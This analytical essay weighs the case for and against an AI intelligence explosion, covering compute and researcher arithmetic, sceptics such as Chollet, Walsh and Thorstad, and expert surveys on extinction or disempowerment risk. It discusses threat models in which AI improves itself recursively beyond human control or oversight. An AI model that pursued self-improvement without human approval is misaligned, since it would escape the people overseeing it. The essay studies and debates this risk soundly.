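The calculation also treats all the compute that OpenAI has for running models as available for research, although the company needs much of it for customers. The 20 million researchers would also duplicate one another's work and have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that the size of any speed-up is uncertain, but suggest it could still be large because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That is plausible, but increasing the number of researchers tenfold could speed up progress less than cutting it by nine-tenths would slow it.

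Another reason to expect a large AI workforce is that training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that a leading model could probably run as hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second, and expected many millions within a few years. The number rises as models grow. Under the usual rule for training language models, a company with 100 times the compute makes its model 10 times as large and trains it on 10 times as much data. Each copy then takes 10 times as much compute to run, so the chips that trained the model can run 10 times as many copies as before. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues had expected something similar in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010). They thought software was holding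 AI back, so there might be a glut of hardware by the time someone wrote the right program.

### Why better chips did not set off a runaway

Chan and colleagues distinguish AI from chip-design tools by the share of the work each can take over. If a design tool does half the work on a new chip instantly, people still do the other half at their old pace, so the whole job can go at most twice as fast. If machines do 90 per cent of the work, the limit is ten times, and at 99 per cent it is a hundred times. If they do all of it, human speed no longer sets a limit.

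People can also move to the tasks that machines can't do. In Eth and Davidson's example, AI can do 95 per cent of tasks, so all the human researchers move to the other 5 per cent, which get 20 times as much effort as before. This assumes that the researchers are equally useful there.

Better chips also never produced more chip designers. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate an engineer, while a company can copy a trained model as often as its chips allow. A better AI model therefore gives the company more workers as well as a better tool. The argument is much weaker if automation is only almost complete, because a company whose machines could never do more than 90 per cent of the work might get a large but limited speed-up, with no runaway.

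### Stakes and lead time

None of this proves that an intelligence explosion will happen, but Chalmers thought that "even a small chance" was reason enough to consider what form it might take and how to influence the outcome. Chan and colleagues add that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, which is longer than an intelligence explosion might allow. Governments that wait for proof may therefore have no time left to prepare.

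Yudkowsky and colleagues made a similar argument in 2010, when AI was much less capable. They admitted that earlier researchers had badly underestimated how hard AI would be, but argued that past failures did not guarantee that AI would never succeed. They also warned that the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence faster than people could develop adequate safety measures.

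Preparing for a disastrous explosion is worthwhile if p × f × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of the explosion, L is the loss it would cause, f is the fraction of that loss that preparation would avert, and C is the cost of preparing. If, for illustration, the loss were 1,000 times the cost of preparing, and preparation would avert a tenth of the loss, p would have to be above 1 per cent. If preparation would avert only a thousandth of the loss, it would not be worthwhile even if the disaster were certain.

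This calculation compares preparing now with doing nothing, but people could also wait for clearer signs and prepare then. Preparing early helps only if those signs would come too late. With the same numbers, the threshold rises from 1 to about 2 per cent if the chance of a timely warning is 50 per cent, and to about 9 per cent if it is 90 per cent. The case for acting early is therefore stronger when the window for responding is short or warning systems are poor.

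If the argument rests on the stakes alone, it would justify concern about any story about the end of the world. One can also imagine a tiny chance that the precautions cause a catastrophe, perhaps by delaying the cure for a future plague. When both probabilities are tiny and guessed, nobody can tell which is larger. Chan and colleagues have more evidence than Good did because people can measure parts of their loop.

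Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive by 2000 is a useful test of the argument from stakes. The stakes were as high in 1965 as they are now, so by that argument governments should have started urgent preparations at once. Those preparations would have achieved very little (f in the formula was close to zero) because nobody knew what such a machine would look like or how to make it safe. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer. For the meantime, they recommended work whose benefits compound, such as better forecasting methods and models of how AI might grow.

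Researchers can now study systems that do part of the work of AI research, so preparation is likely to achieve more than it would have in 1965. Chan and colleagues do not estimate p, but they first ask policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report, in a standard form, how much of their research AI is doing and how fast the research is progressing. Such reporting would be a fairly small burden, would help people estimate p, and would be useful even if no explosion came. A probability of a few per cent seems enough to justify it.

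A long halt to AI research would sacrifice far more, since it would delay medical cures and other benefits. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could also abuse the power to slow research, for instance by holding back every company except a favoured one. A few per cent chance of catastrophe can justify even a halt if one assumes a large enough loss, L, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the size of L, as it would for any other imagined catastrophe.

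## The case that no runaway will come

Any decision about precautions requires an estimate of p, the probability of an intelligence explosion, and many computer scientists, economists and philosophers think p is very small. Some doubt that a machine could improve itself at all. Others accept that it could, but expect progress to stay slow enough for people to follow or to stop not far above human ability. Most of their arguments predate the AI of 2026, which has weakened some far more than others.

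### No mind improves alone

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system. A human brain depends on a human body, a human childhood and a culture full of books and tools, and "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". He added that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. If superhuman AI comes, civilisation as a whole will have built it, and Chollet thought such an AI would be no more able to build its own successor than any one of us is. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology.

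Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) answers Chollet almost line by line. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The theorem is true, but most of those problems have no pattern, and the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule for a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two-thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, and if the coin is fair, it does only slightly worse than assuming so from the start. Some methods are therefore more general than others. Humans, for example, can solve a wider range of problems than octopuses, including how to reach the Moon.

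Yudkowsky also denied that the cleverest people mark the limit of intelligence, any more than the cleverest chimpanzees do. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games, and surpassed human knowledge of the game. This is a good answer to the claim that a mind needs a culture to learn from, but only for Go, because the program could play millions of games against itself and get an exact result for each, and nobody can simulate medicine or politics that way.

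Chollet's essay, despite its title, argues more convincingly that a runaway would be slow than that it is impossible. If AI depends on the rest of civilisation, it may have to advance at civilisation's pace, and Chollet thought that science had made only steady, linear progress. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, AI might progress fifty times faster. Even if that number is wrong, anyone who expects no speed-up at all has to believe that researchers' thinking time hardly matters.

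Chollet's premise that most intelligence lies outside the brain may be right, but his objection is weaker in 2026 because machines now have access to much of that intelligence. Language models learned from the written record of human culture, and agents use the same software, papers and websites as human researchers.

### One system or a whole economy

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI system could leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it might, within weeks or less. Hanson replied that powerful technologies consist of many small innovations by different teams, and that no team stays far ahead for long because they buy, sell and copy one another's work.

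Hanson still expected fast progress. In the same year he wrote that once machines could replace human workers, the world economy might double every month or faster, instead of about every 15 years as it did then. He objects to the claim that a single system would outpace everything around it. If he is right, no single machine or company will take over the world by itself, but people could still lose track of an economy that doubles every month.

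Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet includes an example that also bears on Hanson's view. The chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum led by four chess masters, and Kasparov won. Yudkowsky concluded that people combine their brainpower badly because speech is a slow way to share thoughts, and that machines need not have this limit. However, one chess game is weak evidence about economies, where teams can specialise and trade.

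Events so far have partly supported both of them. Building a leading model takes a worldwide supply of chips and data, and many companies want to automate the work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists four start-ups in the field besides the large AI companies. But much of the feedback takes place inside a few companies that use their own models to write the code for the next ones, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

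### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gave six reasons a runaway might not happen, and suggested that people might have to "painfully" program most of the progress themselves. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied to each reason, although he had published nearly the same objections to a runaway two years earlier.

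| Walsh's argument | Target | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess | Degree | A system that can already do research gets more of it done if it runs faster |
| Human intelligence is not a natural tipping point | Possibility | People build AI at present, so the point at which machines can replace them matters |
| Skill at a task is not skill at improving oneself | Possibility | A machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research |
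| Each improvement may be smaller than the last | Degree | Some sums of ever smaller steps still grow without limit |
| Physics, and perhaps complexity itself, limits intelligence | Degree | The limits may lie far above human ability |
| Some problems are too hard for any computer | Degree | A machine can surpass people without solving every problem |

Walsh and Yampolskiy both rated the argument about self-improvement among the strongest. By 2016 deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people, not speech recognisers, had to improve deep learning itself. Walsh added that people find it far easier to learn a new task than to get better at learning in general. Yampolskiy's reply is true by definition, but it doesn't explain how anyone would build a machine that is better at everything.

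In 2026 the computer scientist Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single request. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many of them, with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it, so the test did not demonstrate recursive self-improvement. But AI systems now do the kind of work on learning algorithms that they did not do in 2016, when Walsh correctly said so.

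The argument from diminishing returns depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If each gain is half the last, as in Walsh's example, improvement soon levels off. Yampolskiy answered with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which has no upper limit even though its terms keep shrinking. He is right about the mathematics, but that sum takes 12,367 terms to reach 10, so growth can be unlimited and still be much too slow to count as an explosion.

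### Whether the growth could last

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a newer and more careful version of this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and asks why anyone should expect explosive growth after that. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

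One model Thorstad criticizes is from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In it, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The growth rate is the effort that goes into improving the machine divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom assumes that effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I. If difficulty stayed constant, the growth rate would be proportional to I, and growth would be exponential. But he also assumes that difficulty falls as 1/I, which makes the growth rate proportional to I², so intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. He supports the assumption of falling difficulty with Moore's law, on the premise that engineers sustained its doublings with roughly constant effort.

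Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind Moore's law rose about eighteenfold. Thorstad sees the same pattern of diminishing returns in drug research, where each billion dollars spent, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He expects machines to face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

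This seriously weakens Bostrom's model, but not the case for every kind of explosion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more effort than the one before. Chip companies had to hire people to supply that effort, but doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, which is far more than 15 per cent growth. Software may be much harder to improve than chips were, and the extra researchers may have to wait for experiments, so this comparison doesn't show that growth would run away. But falling research productivity rules out a runaway only if it outweighs the growth in the number of researchers, and researchers would have to measure whether it does for AI software.

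Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Leading chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. However, Walsh noted that whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

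Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and a single process that nobody can speed up may delay the whole loop. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) reports a simulation of a related idea. An agent chooses which hypotheses to test, and its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best one. An agent that does this 90 per cent of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does it 10 per cent of the time, because each test takes both of them equally long. When tests took a hundred times longer, as they might in a physical laboratory, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of about 9.

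The ceiling exists partly because agents in Luuk's simulation can't invent quicker tests, however clever they are. He also accepts that such delays affect purely digital work much less, and most AI research is digital. Bottlenecks are therefore a better reason to doubt that superintelligent machines would quickly transform medicine or industry than that AI research could speed up.

Thorstad objects to the claimed speed and degree of an intelligence explosion, but he does not call one physically impossible. He also allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Research of that kind may be enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, which is years of progress within months. One can agree with Thorstad that machines won't become thousands of times more intelligent than people and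 still expect a short and very disruptive acceleration.

### Brilliant at one thing

Other sceptics doubted that machines would become general enough to enter the loop. Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* that AI systems were excellent in narrow areas and useless elsewhere. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, and a person had to move the pieces for it. Bundy did not think general AI was impossible, but he had "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect it soon. He worried instead that people would trust such machines outside their narrow expertise.

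The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, complained of "hysteria" about AI in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) and tried to explain why people overrate machines. In the magazine version, which Business Process Incubator reprinted as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he counted the singularity among the "things that are not going to happen". One of his seven errors is confusing performance with competence. When a person does one task well, others can guess what else that person can do, but the same guess about a machine is often wrong. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) concluded from the essay that anyone who predicts a leap from narrow to general AI should be able to explain where it will come from.

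Recent progress has weakened this objection more than any other. A single model can now write software, solve hard mathematical problems and draft research papers, and Conitzer finds it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as still saying that scientists were not about to lose their jobs to AI programs. Scientists have kept their jobs, but AI now does some of their work. AI has become much more general, even though nobody in 2017 could have given Boing Boing a full explanation of how it would.

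Brooks's distinction between performance and competence has held up better. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. He describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Human researchers graded the results. The agents were good at the engineering but failed badly at the research, because they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

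Today's AI is uneven rather than narrow, so the objection is now mostly about how fast a runaway could happen, not whether one is possible in the near future. If people still have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, they limit the speed of the self-improvement loop. But an argument about what machines can't do depends on the latest test, and the 2026 experiment may soon be out of date as well.

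### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis found "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. By his account, every experiment in self-improvement produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers came up with every major new method between 2023 and 2025. He also argued that progress was getting more expensive. Spending on AI research and development rose from 52 billion dollars in 2020 to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

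Neither of El Louadi's two charts is good evidence against a runaway. One tracks scores on MMLU, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, so yearly gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, however fast they are improving in other ways. He calculated the "observed" line in the other chart from the growth in training compute, using a fixed formula, rather than measuring it. That line would show smooth progress since 2012, with no sudden acceleration, even if AI had begun to improve itself.

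Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much sixty years without an intelligence explosion count as evidence. It puts the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 62, or 1.6 per cent, and the chance within ten years at about 14 per cent. But an explosion requires machines that can do AI research, and for most of those years there were none. If only the last three years count, the rule gives 20 per cent for the next year. These figures are not forecasts, since the rule ignores everything except the number of years. They do show that the estimate depends heavily on which years one counts, and that even the full sixty don't make the chance of an explosion negligible.

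El Louadi presents the record as a reason to doubt that an explosion is near, not as proof that one is impossible. The argument still has some force because nobody has yet observed a runaway, and in September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam could reasonably title a sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). But the claim that people do all the work of improving AI has become harder to defend within a year. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its software.

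### Caution, hype and motive

Some people discount the whole debate because of who is taking part in it. Academics learned to talk about current results and avoid predictions because earlier AI researchers had promised far too much, and the field had a bad reputation during the "AI winters" that followed. Conitzer recalls being taken aback at the 2017 Asilomar meeting when a stranger opened a conversation by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen.

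Companies have the opposite incentive. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". An academic promptly denied this in *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned a report on how much AI was speeding up its research, and that the report came out about two weeks before the company planned to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

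These motives are real, but they don't settle whether a runaway will come. A company about to sell shares has reason to make bold claims whether or not they are true, so its claims are weak evidence that an explosion is near and no evidence against one. Academics who remember the AI winters would also be cautious whether or not a runaway was coming. Conitzer doubts that a company would advertise its product by warning how much damage it could do, although investors can also take such a warning as a sign that the product is powerful. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, refuses to dismiss the believers as charlatans, since they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. That is a good reason to listen to them, but they could still be wrong.

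Motive matters more when outsiders can't check a claim. METR, which wrote the report for Anthropic, said the company had removed the most useful evidence from the published version, supposedly because it might help competitors. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR and on Anthropic, which has a great deal to gain, so the estimate deserves less weight. Conitzer's experiment doesn't require the same trust, because anyone with access to a similar AI system can repeat it.

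## How many AI researchers hold each view

Essays and open letters show that serious researchers hold each view, but not how many do. The best published surveys suggest that AI researchers are split almost evenly over the argument for an intelligence explosion, and that the typical researcher sees about a 5 per cent chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Both results date from 2023, before AI wrote most of the new code at companies such as Anthropic, and the 5 per cent figure depends heavily on the wording of the question.

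### An even split over the explosion

Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, the research group that reproduced Etzioni's 2016 poll. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. It offered them 50 dollars each and received 2,778 replies, 15 per cent of those it could reach. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Most respondents saw only a random selection of the questions, so some results rest on a few hundred answers.

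About 300 people assessed the case for an intelligence explosion. In the version they read, AI systems do nearly all research and development, so better AI speeds up technology, including AI itself. In less than five years, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Respondents chose how likely they found this argument to be "broadly correct", and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full spread:

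| Answer | Share of 299 replies |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Among researchers, 53 per cent give the argument at least an even chance, and 71 per cent don't think it likely. The 24 per cent who give it about an even chance are counted in both figures, so a believer and a sceptic could each accurately cite the one that favours their view.

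The survey's argument differs slightly from the one Chan and colleagues make. It requires all technology to speed up tenfold, while theirs requires only AI progress to do so, so some people who chose "unlikely" might accept the narrower claim. But the survey's argument also assumes AI that already does nearly all research, so someone could think the argument correct and still doubt that such AI will ever exist.

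Other respondents in 2023 had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent thought a dramatic speed-up in technology, for instance tenfold, was unlikely within two years of that point (20 per cent) but likely within thirty (80 per cent). The median estimates for machines vastly better than people at every profession were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty.

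These opinions have changed little since 2016, when all the medians were the same except the last, which was 50 per cent instead of 60. But between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers thought high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and its rivals seem to have convinced many of them that powerful AI was nearer, without changing their minds about its consequences.

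Respondents also seemed to doubt Chan and colleagues' suggestion that AI may take over AI research before most other work. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, they most often named one in computing and mathematics, according to the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). This may reflect inside knowledge, or respondents may know the difficulties of their own job better than those of nursing.

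AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The published editions so far were therefore all conducted before the arrival of the AI agents that now do much of the coding at AI companies.

### What "5 per cent" means

AI Impacts put three versions of a question about extinction to different random groups. Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the period differed:

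| Version of the question | Replies | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Headlines reported this result as a 5 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, although the question also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered. The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates.

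The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the people asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high, and the groups are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Psychologists have often found that people judge a specific story more probable than a general one that includes it, which may explain the difference.

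Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every job only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. When respondents had to name the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance, their answers put it 17 years away, compared with 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but their 5 per cent estimate should not be treated as a measurement in calculations.

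The survey is better evidence against the claim that only a fringe is worried. In every version of the question, most respondents gave a probability of at least 5 per cent. Even among the 68 per cent who thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

Although 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents also read Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31 per cent thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems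 in AI, and 30 per cent thought it less valuable. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose slower and 38 per cent chose faster.

### Who answers and who declines

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who objected to the extinction question, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that several of them required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to some of the questions, but not to the three in the table above.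 Van Erven's applies to all three, since even the one about losing control doesn't describe how that would lead to extinction.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard, and she criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the conferences on AI ethics. She was right about junior people, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average invitee. But this hardly affected the result, because 59 per cent of the highly cited respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5 per cent or more, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. The figure was 48 per cent among respondents with 20 or more years in their field.

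Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has good evidence that the 5 per cent median does not come from worried people being more likely to answer. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". By contrast, the invitation to a 2012–2013 survey, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller 2025), told recipients that their answers would be used in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Of those who started Grace's survey, 95 per cent finished it, so few people left in protest at the questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent.

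Grace accepts that some people refuse for Dietterich's reasons. A very small informal poll suggested that they might make up 10 per cent of non-respondents, though she thinks that figure is too high. If it is correct, if all of them would have answered zero, and if the other non-respondents think like the respondents, then the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers instead of the 50th. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile was also 5 per cent. The last assumption is the weakest, because 85 per cent of the people reached did not reply. Other surveys have the same problem. By Grace's account, a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues was 50 per cent larger, but only 4 per cent of those invited replied.

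People in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to reply as the average. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, whose respondents were less cited and more often academic than the people who didn't answer. Large surveys therefore underrepresent the companies where AI is already doing some of the research.

### Twenty-five interviews

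For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five worked at other firms or non-profits.

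Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive. Since 20 and 16 add up to 11 more than 25, at least 11 people must have both named the risk and expressed these doubts.

In 18 interviews, people described automated research as a risk that makes other AI risks worse by speeding everything up, and in 17 they feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. People can consistently hold both fears without expecting a runaway, because a steady doubling of the pace of AI research could leave a legislature years behind.

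The doubts were mostly about bottlenecks. Eleven people mentioned compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which.

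Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would need new breakthroughs. Everyone at a frontier company reported regular discussions of recursive improvement at work. One PhD student said anyone who raises such themes in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers probably have better evidence about the pace of progress, because they have seen it from inside and watched earlier objections fail. But their employers also attract believers and gain from bold forecasts.

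The 2023 survey shows no such gap on extinction, as industry and academia both had a median of 5 per cent. The interviews and the survey may both be right, since "industry" includes every company that employs AI researchers and only a handful of those are frontier companies. Another interview is harder to reconcile with the survey. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, or think it is years away. But in 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was 10 per cent, twice that of North Americans and Europeans. Interviews are a poor way to estimate how many people hold a view, though they are useful for learning why people hold it.

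Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One example is a rule that no AI system may improve itself without human approval. Even supporters saw that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to enforce. One participant worried that a limit could be set so early that it blocks useful work or too late to be useful. Five people clearly preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, which is close to the first request of Chan and colleagues.

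Transparency matters more if companies keep their best research systems to themselves. Many participants expected companies to do this, but it is unclear how many. In their abstract, Field and colleagues put the number at 17 of 25, but in their results they put it at half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question.

The sample was not random, and Field and colleagues don't claim that it shows a consensus. They invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Seven of the 25 had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight came from relevant conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues tried to include dissenters, but people who agree to spend an hour on this subject probably think it matters, so the 20 out of 25 can't be read as 80 per cent of AI researchers. A difference of two or three interviews also means very little,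 because Field identified the themes without a second reader, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants by their views on several questions, including how seriously they took the risk.

### Worried leaders and mixed panels

The highest estimates come from people who work on such risks. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the range was 5 to 95 per cent. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and one respondent who saw a significant chance of disempowerment put extinction below 10 per cent. But the median is probably high mainly because of who attended, since people who think a risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing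 it.

In a survey for AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research, by contrast, about three-quarters of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI with general human-level ability. Their doubts were about one route to powerful AI, and someone who shares them could still expect an intelligence explosion if researchers found another route.

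The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a more varied panel. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in August and September 2025, but only 63 were computer scientists. The others were economists, industry professionals and policy think tank staff. The institute also surveyed 58 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

*Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, misreported one of the panel's forecasts. It said the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose that scenario as the best match for events. The institute later corrected the wording. Someone who thinks rapid progress almost impossible could still expect a quarter of the panel to choose that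 scenario.

In the institute's June 2026 report, experts and superforecasters predicted when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it would happen this century, the median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. At the summit, 2033 was the median estimate of the year when there would be an even chance that AI could fully automate more than 90 per cent of jobs, including physical ones.

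### Why builders can be poor forecasters

People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know when it will reach a given level or how it will affect the world. The timing depends on investment, chip supply and law as well as on algorithms. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists have often made poor forecasts about their own subjects, and that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents.

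At least one recent forecast of AI progress was much too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved that share of one set of those problems soon after the survey closed.

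Researchers have also set dates too early, at least by their own later judgement. When AI Impacts asked again in 2022 and 2023, they gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. So moving every date earlier would not correct their forecasts.

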